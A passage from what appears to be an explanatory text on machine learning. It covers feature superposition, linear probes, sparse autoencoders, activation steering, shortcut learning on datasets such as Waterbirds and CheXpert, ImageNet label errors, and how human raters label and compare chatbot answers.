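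When one feature is active, the other two give false readings of −0.5, which the ReLU removes. When two are active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, the layer looks the same as when none are.

Packing therefore works only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on only 0.03% of inputs, whereas a network that dropped one feature to keep the other two exact would make an error on 1%. But if each feature is active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on half of all inputs, so packing causes errors as often as dropping a feature would.

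Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When they were rare enough, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. In that arrangement, an active feature causes false readings of 0.31 for its neighbours. A ReLU removes only negative values, so the network also has to subtract a constant. Larger layers have far more room for features, since two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.1.

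Superposition also explains why some neurons have several meanings. In the example, the first neuron's activity depends on all three features and the second neuron's depends on B and C, so neither neuron represents a single feature.

### Linear probes

If researchers already know which feature they want, they can look for its direction with a linear probe. They run the model on labelled examples, record the activations in one layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of those activations. The probe's weights are the direction. For instance, one of the datasets used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) contains newspaper headlines labelled by whether they were on the front page.

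A probe that does well on held-out examples shows that the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also rely on something that merely accompanies the feature in the labelled examples, and it can only find features that somebody thought to label.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, look for features without labels. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

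x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b.

Each dⱼ is a direction, and together the directions form a dictionary of candidate features. The numbers in z are called latents, and b is a constant vector. The standard objective is to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The left-hand term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the right-hand term penalises using many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. In the three-feature example, the activations (0.5, 0.87) equal both A + B and 2A + 2B + C, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty is 2λ for A + B and 5λ for 2A + 2B + C, so the objective favours A + B, which is the correct combination.

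However, the objective can favour a wrong dictionary. If A and B often occur together, a larger dictionary could include a single direction for their sum, which would reduce the penalty from 2λ to λ. So an SAE may merge features that the network keeps separate, and a good score on the objective doesn't prove that the dictionary matches the model's features.

Early SAEs trained on small language models had latents for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers soon trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents or more, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers usually use automated interpretability. They ask a language model to describe what activates a latent, then test whether a model given that description can predict where the latent is active.

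### How much the dictionaries prove

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this method on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained SAEs on the Pythia family of transformers, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies can't do anything useful, but in many settings their latents got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual input, and the scores fell almost to chance.

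A plausible explanation is that text is already made of rare, distinct units (words), and a random network preserves much of this structure. A latent that responds only to the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing. The SAEs did reveal an effect of training that the usual scores didn't capture. In later layers of the trained models, latents responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those from random models mostly responded to only one or a few.

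Researchers can't check a dictionary against a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four types of SAE on artificial activations, which they made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the best type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type recovered 3 out of 3,200. The failure therefore depends partly on the SAE's design.

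Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near random values. These restricted versions did nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
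| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The mildest restriction still leaves room for learning, because it only requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A direction can meet that requirement and still have a similarity of up to about 0.6 with a learned feature at right angles to the starting point. The small gaps therefore cast more doubt on the tests than on the features.

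Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs are useful for a practical task by training classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, for 113 datasets. Some were ordinary classifiers such as linear probes, and others, called SAE probes, used only a few SAE latents. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data. They picked an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average test result. SAEs also brought no consistent benefit when there were few examples, when one class was rare, when some labels were wrong, or when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the lead researchers write that they had wanted SAEs to win, but that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative.

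Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A linear probe scored 0.999 on new datasets with new jailbreaks, where 1 means the probe ranked every harmful request above every harmless one. A probe using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new data. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse there, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

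Smith and colleagues did find SAEs helpful for inspecting their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples included questions. They fixed the data before training the final probes, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Still, Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar problems in data. The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

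Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that these experiments don't test the main claims about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, he argued, because a classifier that uses only a few understandable concepts needn't generalise better than one that uses everything. If so, the result counts against a hope about interpretability in general. He would rather use SAEs where labels can't isolate the unwanted feature. For instance, in earlier work his team had removed a classifier's reliance on gender by picking out the relevant latents, without any data labelled to separate gender from profession. (He conceded that simply deleting gendered words also works well on this task.)

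The DeepMind side replied that detecting harmful requests is the kind of task SAEs should help with, and that the size of the gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. DeepMind had also based its decision on several other failures. But the two sides agreed that SAEs are more like clustering algorithms than a way to discover a model's true features. Researchers can use them that way to come up with hypotheses, which they then have to test by other means.

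### Changing the activations

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature. Researchers can add the feature's direction to the activations, remove it, or swap it for another while the model runs. If the output changes as predicted, and comparable changes in other directions have no such effect, the feature affects the output.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did many such experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They found their directions with a method called the Jacobian lens, which needs neither labels nor an SAE. It uses the chain rule, as backpropagation does, to calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the scores of output tokens, at the current position or later in the text. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives each token in the vocabulary a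 direction at each layer. Moving the activations along that direction makes the model more likely to output that token.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its middle layers are strongly active along the direction for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, swapped the two amounts, and changed nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

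The model seems to identify the animal before it computes the number of legs, because swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

The swaps also show why a probe alone can't establish that a model uses a feature for a given task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, though, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have found the "Spanish" direction active in all three tasks, but only the first two depended on it.

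The lens can also miss a feature that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right point, so it must have had some information about length, but the lens showed no numbers in the activations. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens.

The lens misses most of what the activations contain. Gurnee and colleagues took the average activations for prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and separated the part that a few lens directions could account for. This part made up only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when the model was asked to name something it was thinking of, replacing this part with another concept's brought the new concept into its top five answers on 59% of trials, while replacing the rest at equal strength did so on only 5%. A small part of the activations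 can have most of the influence on what a model reports. This suggests that explaining variance, as SAEs try to do, is a poor guide to what matters for a particular behaviour.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these directions to the "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience about which information in the brain is available for speech and reasoning, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences. They acknowledge that the lens is approximate and covers only single-token concepts. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the network, and some swaps fail. When they swapped the direction for one country, month, animal or number with that for another in questions about it, the answer they expected from the swap ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The main experiments are on Anthropic's models, although *J-Space*,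 an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Directions, curves or something else

These methods mostly assume that features are directions, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. One can often stretch a layer's activations and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, which changes the angles between features but not the model's output. Whether two features are at right angles may therefore depend on which version of the activations researchers use.

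The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the direction that reads it, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the two can be almost at right angles. For example, suppose a layer stores one feature along (1, 0) and another along (1, −0.1), less than 6 degrees apart. The dot product with (1, 10) is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so (1, 10) separates them even though it is 84 degrees away from the direction it reads. But a reading vector this long also amplifies noise. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, the storing and reading directions can't be this far apart, and different features need nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers who find a direction with a probe therefore can't assume that adding it to the activations is the right way to insert the feature.

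According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), some features in language models are almost certainly not separate directions that work the same way everywhere. But directions approximate many features well, including sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and changing the activations along these directions reliably changes the model's behaviour. A larger change often has a larger effect, at least within a certain range.

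Some features seem to lie on curves instead. The hours on a clock, for example, fit on a circle, because 11 is close to 1. A circle needs two dimensions, and the direction that leads to a later hour is different at every point. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) cites ample evidence of curved features in language models, and studies how models represent quantities such as the mean and standard deviation of a distribution. It also considers whether activations could be sums of positions on several curved surfaces, much as the linear hypothesis treats them as sums of directions. Adding a fixed direction to activations on a curved surface can move them off it, to a point that normal inputs don't produce. An SAE could still reconstruct a circle accurately by giving each short arc its own latent, but its dictionary would then list many features where the model has one.

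## When the network learns a shortcut instead of the intended feature

A label marks one output as correct but carries no information about why it is correct. If every waterbird in a training set appears in front of water and every landbird in front of land, a network that looks only at the background can reach the same loss as one that recognises birds. The labels reward both features equally, so the network tends to use whichever it learns more easily. If it uses the background, it has learned a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the network. (Ratings leave the same gap, since a rater who prefers one answer to another doesn't record which property of the answer made the difference.)

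### Waterbirds on land

Real training data usually contain some exceptions. Researchers often study shortcuts with a dataset called Waterbirds, which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues used in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). It combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds, so that in the training set 95% of waterbirds are in front of water and 95% of landbirds are in front of land. A simplified version with 1,000 photographs, half of each kind of bird, looks like this:

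| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds | 25 | 475 |

The rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" is right on 950 photographs, or 95%, and wrong on all 50 mismatched ones. In the Waterbirds test set, half of each kind of bird has each background, so the same rule would do no better than guessing. Because average accuracy can hide this failure, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which here is the network's lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

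There is little pressure on the network to learn about birds, because the background alone removes 71% of the loss. Giving both classes a probability of 0.5 results in an average cross-entropy loss of 0.693, and giving 0.95 to the class suggested by the background reduces it to 0.199. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 50 mismatched photographs. The network could remove this part by learning to recognise birds or by memorising the 50 photographs. Either would bring training accuracy to 100%, and memorising 50 photographs is easy for a network that can memorise 50,000 random labels.

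Networks trained on Waterbirds do better than the background rule. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that had been pretrained on ImageNet. It classified 84.1% of the test images correctly on average and 69.1% in the worst group. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% accuracy for the rare groups. These networks evidently use both the bird and the background.

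### Textures, hospitals and negations

Waterbirds is artificial, but ordinary datasets contain shortcuts too. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. For a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and "cat" wasn't among its top three answers. People rely mainly on shape. The same type of network learned to use shape when trained on a modified ImageNet in which texture was no longer a reliable cue, so the preference for texture isn't built into the architecture.

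In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that their performance varied between hospitals. Such a network may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Suppose 80% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, but only 10% of those from another. With 1,000 X-rays from each, a network that recognised only the hospital would be right 85% of the time, but this cue would be useless at a third hospital.

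Gourabathina and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training had an average accuracy of 88.6% on CheXpert, another set of chest X-rays, but only 41.7% in the worst demographic group. This shows that a network can be accurate on average and still do very poorly for some patients. It doesn't show that the network used hospital cues, because the groups were demographic.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) write in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that scaling up models has not solved the problem, and that large language models also exploit quirks of particular datasets. A well-known example from language is MultiNLI, a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are more common in the contradictions, so a model can use them without comparing the sentences. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations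 with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) show pairs of Waterbirds images that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, represents as very similar. The pairs share a background but show quite different birds. These examples don't establish how often newer models rely on shortcuts.

### Why training prefers the shortcut

Simplicity bias explains part of this, because a background is usually easier to learn than a bird. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show mathematically how an easy feature can also hinder the learning of a harder one. They start with the Neural LoFi puzzle above, in which the label depends on whether x₁ and x₂ are equal. They then add a third input, x₃, that matches the label in most examples, and many further inputs that are pure noise. The relation between x₁ and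 x₂ corresponds to the bird in the photographs, and x₃ corresponds to the background. The share of examples in which x₃ doesn't match the label is λ, which is 0.05 for the photographs.

The network has two layers, and stochastic gradient descent trains both at once. Training goes through three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so that all units push the output in the direction of x₃.
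2. The weights on x₃ then grow exponentially. The intended feature also grows, but x₃ has a large head start because, unlike x₁ or x₂, it predicts the label by itself. By the end of this phase, the network's answers depend almost entirely on x₃.
3. For the rest of training, the shortcut grows more slowly, and the intended feature hardly grows at all.

Once the network has learned the shortcut, much less error remains from which it can learn the intended feature. In the example of the 1,000 photographs, the strength of the push from each photograph depends on the difference between the network's probability and the label. At the start, this difference is 0.5 for every photograph, so the total push towards the bird feature is 500. Once the network outputs 0.95 for the class suggested by the background, the 950 matching photographs contribute only 0.05 each and the 50 mismatched ones 0.95 each,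 for a total of 47.5 + 47.5 = 95, or 19% of the original push. The background feature then stops growing because the matching and mismatched photographs push it equally in opposite directions.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on matching examples and 0% on mismatched ones. This holds even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the intended feature if there were no shortcut. But the proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, and it assumes very large mini-batches, small initial weights, inputs of +1 or −1, and a single shortcut. Each training step also uses fresh examples, so the network can't memorise the exceptions as it could in a real dataset.

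If λ stays fixed, longer training may help. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network eventually learned the intended feature when λ was large enough. It did so in separate hidden units and kept the shortcut in others. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but for a simplified network with one hidden unit, they calculate that the intended feature initially grows at the rate

2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ).

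The table uses their formulas to estimate when the intended feature overtakes the shortcut, assuming the shortcut is already fully learned and the intended feature starts at a strength of 0.01. Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Share of mismatched examples | Growth rate of the intended feature | Time to overtake the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 11 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 18 |
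| 1% | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 404 |

When exceptions are rare, a developer could easily stop training before the network has learned the intended feature.

Mini-batch size may also matter. Li and colleagues model training as a competition between examples that favour the shortcut and examples that favour the intended feature. In their theory, computing the gradient on all the data at once favours the shortcut, and small mini-batches favour the intended feature. In an experiment with coloured digits, they also found that networks trained with smaller mini-batches relied less on colour. These results don't contradict the XOR proof, which uses very large mini-batches that average out most of the noise. But Li and colleagues assume that the network already has separate parts for the two features, so their theory can't explain how the intended feature forms.

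*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains shortcut learning differently, using the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns across the inputs that a lazy network learns independently of each other. The remaining error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate, t is the number of steps and κ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

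They calculate the eigenvalues for a linear network whose inputs form clusters, with more examples in some than in others. In the simplest case, the clusters' centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, and every cluster has the same variance σ². A cluster containing a share π of the data then has the eigenvalue σ² + π. If training minimises the squared error, the feature that points to this cluster ends up with the weight

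π / (σ² + π).

Suppose each of the four groups of photographs is such a cluster. The two matching groups each have a share of 0.475, and the two mismatched ones 0.025. When the variance within each group is 0.01, the network learns the matching groups' features 14 times as fast as the mismatched groups', but the final weights are fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.71. When the variance is 1, it learns them only 1.4 times as fast, but the matching groups' final weight is 13 times as large (0.32 against 0.024). So in this model, when examples within a group vary a lot, the common groups dominate the network however long it trains.

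Lim and colleagues show that cross-entropy can't be the only cause of the imbalance, because the imbalance persists with squared error and with a penalty on large outputs. Other researchers had blamed cross-entropy, which encourages a network to keep widening the gap between the right and wrong scores.

Their theory covers linear networks, but they also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of faces. The shortcut predicted the true label imperfectly, yet it was more closely aligned with the large eigenvalues than the label itself. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they had identified the shortcuts by inspecting the trained network's predictions.

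Fazla and Hashemi tested the order of learning more directly. While training a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, they showed it the bird and the background separately, and its response to the background settled much sooner. They also derive a condition for the shortcut to dominate early training in a lazy network:

strength of the shortcut × (2α − 1) > strength of the intended feature,

where α is the share of matching examples. At α = 0.95, the shortcut wins unless the intended feature is at least 90% as strong. At α = 0.75, the intended feature needs to be only half as strong, and at α = 0.5 the shortcut has no advantage.

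### Useful features that people can't see

The unintended features described so far fail when circumstances change. A network can also use unintended features that work well on new data. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such errors result from non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that tiny changes to the input can reverse. People can't make sense of these patterns. In the key experiment, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that a network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset would look mislabelled, with a dog labelled "cat", for example. But a new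 network trained on these images could classify unaltered ones. In one version, everything a person could see in the images was systematically paired with the wrong class, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations.

Non-robust features count as shortcuts under some definitions but not others. Li and colleagues list three definitions in current use: a feature that fails when the data change, a feature that doesn't cause the label, and a feature that small alterations can reverse. Non-robust features meet the third by definition, but they can pass an ordinary held-out test. If a network will only process normal photographs, using them isn't a mistake, and removing them has a drawback. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, most defences against adversarial examples reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. If an attacker can alter the inputs, or if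 people need to understand why the network produces its outputs, the same features become a serious problem.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that networks can learn useful, non-robust features but points out that some adversarial examples don't use them. These examples are bugs, because they exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights.

### What the remedies need to know

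To prevent a shortcut, developers have to supply information that the labels leave out, or make an assumption that replaces it.

Developers can collect more varied data, such as photographs of waterbirds on land, but they need to know which cue to vary. Geirhos and Michaelis could make their network use shape because they already knew texture was the problem. With more data of the same kind, the background still predicts the label just as well, although a larger dataset can lead the network to use a feature that is harder to learn but predicts better. Pooling X-rays from several hospitals can even create a shortcut if the disease is more common at some of them.

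Fazla and Hashemi choose better training data without knowing the background of each photograph. They train one network to learn whatever is easiest and a second to learn what the first missed, then use both networks' losses to select informative examples. With 10% of the Waterbirds training data, the method improved worst-group accuracy by about 11 percentage points over ordinary training. It has to assume that the easy feature is the unwanted one, which would be wrong for a dataset where the intended feature is the easiest.

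Developers can also give more weight to rare groups. If each of the 50 mismatched photographs counts 19 times, together they count as much as the 950 matching ones, and the background no longer predicts the label. A related method, Group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. It requires a group label for every training example. With these labels, it raised accuracy on the rare groups of Waterbirds from 60% to 83% in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*.

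Just Train Twice tries to avoid that requirement. It trains a network once, gives more weight to the examples the network got wrong, and trains again. This works if the mistakes are mostly in the rare groups, so the first round has to be long enough for the network to learn the shortcut, but not so long that it memorises the exceptions and stops getting them wrong. The original version used group labels to choose settings such as the length of the first round, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds. When Gourabathina and colleagues chose the settings without group labels, it reached only 71.2%, little better than ordinary training.

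Deep Feature Reweighting takes less computation. It keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer on a small, balanced set of examples, which usually need group labels. It also assumes that the network has learned the intended feature but gives it too little weight. The XOR simulations with a larger share of exceptions support this assumption, since the two features ended up in separate hidden units. When exceptions are extremely rare, the network may have no intended feature to reweight.

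Gourabathina and colleagues compared these methods without group labels. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. CelebA is a dataset of faces. The task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people in the dataset are women.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 66.4 | 41.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 65.1 | 60.4 |
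| Last-layer retraining | 89.0 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 75.8 |

Retraining the last layer did very well on the three image datasets, but slightly worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. The researchers' own method adds a small correction to the last layer where the network tends to be wrong, and it beat ordinary training on all four datasets. They acknowledge that the method can't recover a feature the network never learned.

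Group labels can also be incomplete. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that when at least one particular group is left off the list, either ordinary training was already optimal for the worst of the remaining groups, or some solution that is optimal in that sense does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training. Their proof doesn't establish which group this is, or that every omitted group suffers. But a hospital that balances its data by sex and age could make its classifier worse for patients with a rare form of a disease.

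Even a complete list of groups may be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the rare groups in Waterbirds but kept the same four combinations of bird and background. The worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped noticeably. In a similar test with coloured digits, where the groups also stayed the same, last-layer retraining did much worse.

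## The people who write the labels and rate the answers

The remedies for shortcuts assume that the labels are correct, but a fair number are wrong in ImageNet, the dataset used to train many of the classifiers described above. Many of the errors stem from the question that the labellers had to answer.

### How ImageNet got its labels

According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the researchers started from a category, entered its name and synonyms into several search engines, and showed the resulting images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for money. The workers read a definition of the category and said whether each image contained such an object, so nobody had to pick the best of 1,000 categories for each photograph.

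Several workers voted on each image. For every category, the researchers first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images, to find out how many votes the rest needed. "Burmese cat" might need five, and "cat" far fewer. When the researchers later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five errors, so 99.7% of the labels seemed to be right.

Later studies found many more problems, partly because their question was harder. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows an image of a feather boa labelled "quill" and one of a school bus labelled "passenger car". A worker asked only whether the first image showed a quill could easily say yes. Many images also contain several objects, and their label often just reflects what the researchers had searched for. A few categories are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

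### Counting the wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained classifier to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged image and said whether it showed the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as an error unless at least three of the five chose it. That left 2,916 errors, or about 6% of the validation set:

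| Workers' verdict | Images |
|---|---|
| The classifier's suggestion is right | 1,428 |
| Both labels fit | 597 |
| Neither label fits | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

Only 1,721 of these labels (3.4% of the validation set) are plainly wrong. But experts also found a problem with 16% of the images the classifier had not flagged, mostly because both labels fitted. Including these would bring the total to around 20%.

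Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) published the newest count in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The estimates vary so much largely because it isn't obvious what counts as an error. For example, annotators have to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, or a face in a mirror as a face. Volkov and colleagues had hoped to settle such questions in advance, but new cases kept turning up and they had to revise their rules partway through.

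Wrong test labels could make a worse model look better. When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the overall ranking of 34 models hardly changed, but the ranking on the 1,428 correctable images alone almost reversed. A large network called NASNet fell from 1st place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last place to 1st. Part of this reversal is unavoidable, since a prediction can't match both the wrong label and the corrected one. But the models had not trained on these images, so the larger ones must have picked up patterns in the labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if the share of correctable images rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

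Beyer and colleagues found something similar when they collected new labels by asking raters about up to eight possible labels side by side. Among the less accurate half of their models, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

Photographs of desktop computers help explain some of the missing progress. They usually also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match ImageNet's label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. These models had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. This raises their scores on an ordinary held-out test, because the test labels come from the same procedure as the training labels.

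### What a rater sees

A person who rates a chatbot usually sees a prompt, or a whole conversation, and two or more answers. Nathan Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes most of the forms that feedback can take, each of which leaves out some information.

| Form | What the person does | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | How much better it is, and whether either is good |
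| Comparative scale | Marks how strongly they prefer A or B | Whether either is good |
| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | The size of the gaps |
| Score | Gives one answer a number, say from 1 to 5 | A common standard, since people use the numbers differently |
| Rubric | Checks an answer against a list of criteria | Anything not on the list |
| Critique or correction | Explains what is wrong, or rewrites the answer | A simple number to train on |
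| Thumbs up or down | Reacts to an answer during normal use | What the user would have preferred, and the views of those who don't click |

Developers mostly train on comparisons between answers. Ranking is an efficient way to collect them, because putting four answers in order gives six comparisons. Anthropic's early raters showed how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the researchers kept only which answer each rater preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. The preferred answer may also be wrong, if the other one was worse.

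Instructions strongly influence which answers raters prefer. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 labellers through the companies Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022). Ouyang and colleagues report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that they gave candidates a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. Labellers had to put helpfulness to the user first during the model's training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could therefore prefer an answer to a dangerous request during training and reject it in the evaluation, while following the instructions both times.

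Some of OpenAI's current instructions have leaked. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, says that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which summarises his report, adds that contractors also see a summary of the user's past chats. The contractors write down what the user was trying to do, then criticise several replies and rate them from 1 to 7. They mark replies down for flattery, too many emojis and "AI-speak". ChatGPT is allowed to write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to".

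Contractors flag only obvious factual mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, another summary of the same report. A high rating from this project is therefore better evidence of a reply's style than of its accuracy. One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. If so, ratings from different weeks may differ because OpenAI changed the guidelines, even if the rater's judgment stayed the same.

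### Error and disagreement

The labellers who provided InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who provided no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was no better in a newer dataset, *HREF* (2024), where it ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the type of task. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because HREF compared each rater with the other three. HREF's 16 raters all had university degrees and had passed a test by getting at least nine out of ten easy comparisons right.

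An agreement rate of about 72% could come from raters' mistakes or from differences in taste. Suppose one answer is always better, and each rater independently picks it 83% of the time. Two raters then agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of comparisons. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, everyone agrees on 44% of comparisons, and tastes are evenly divided on the other 56%. Two raters again agree on 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 72%. Extra raters would help correct mistakes, but they can't settle differences in taste.

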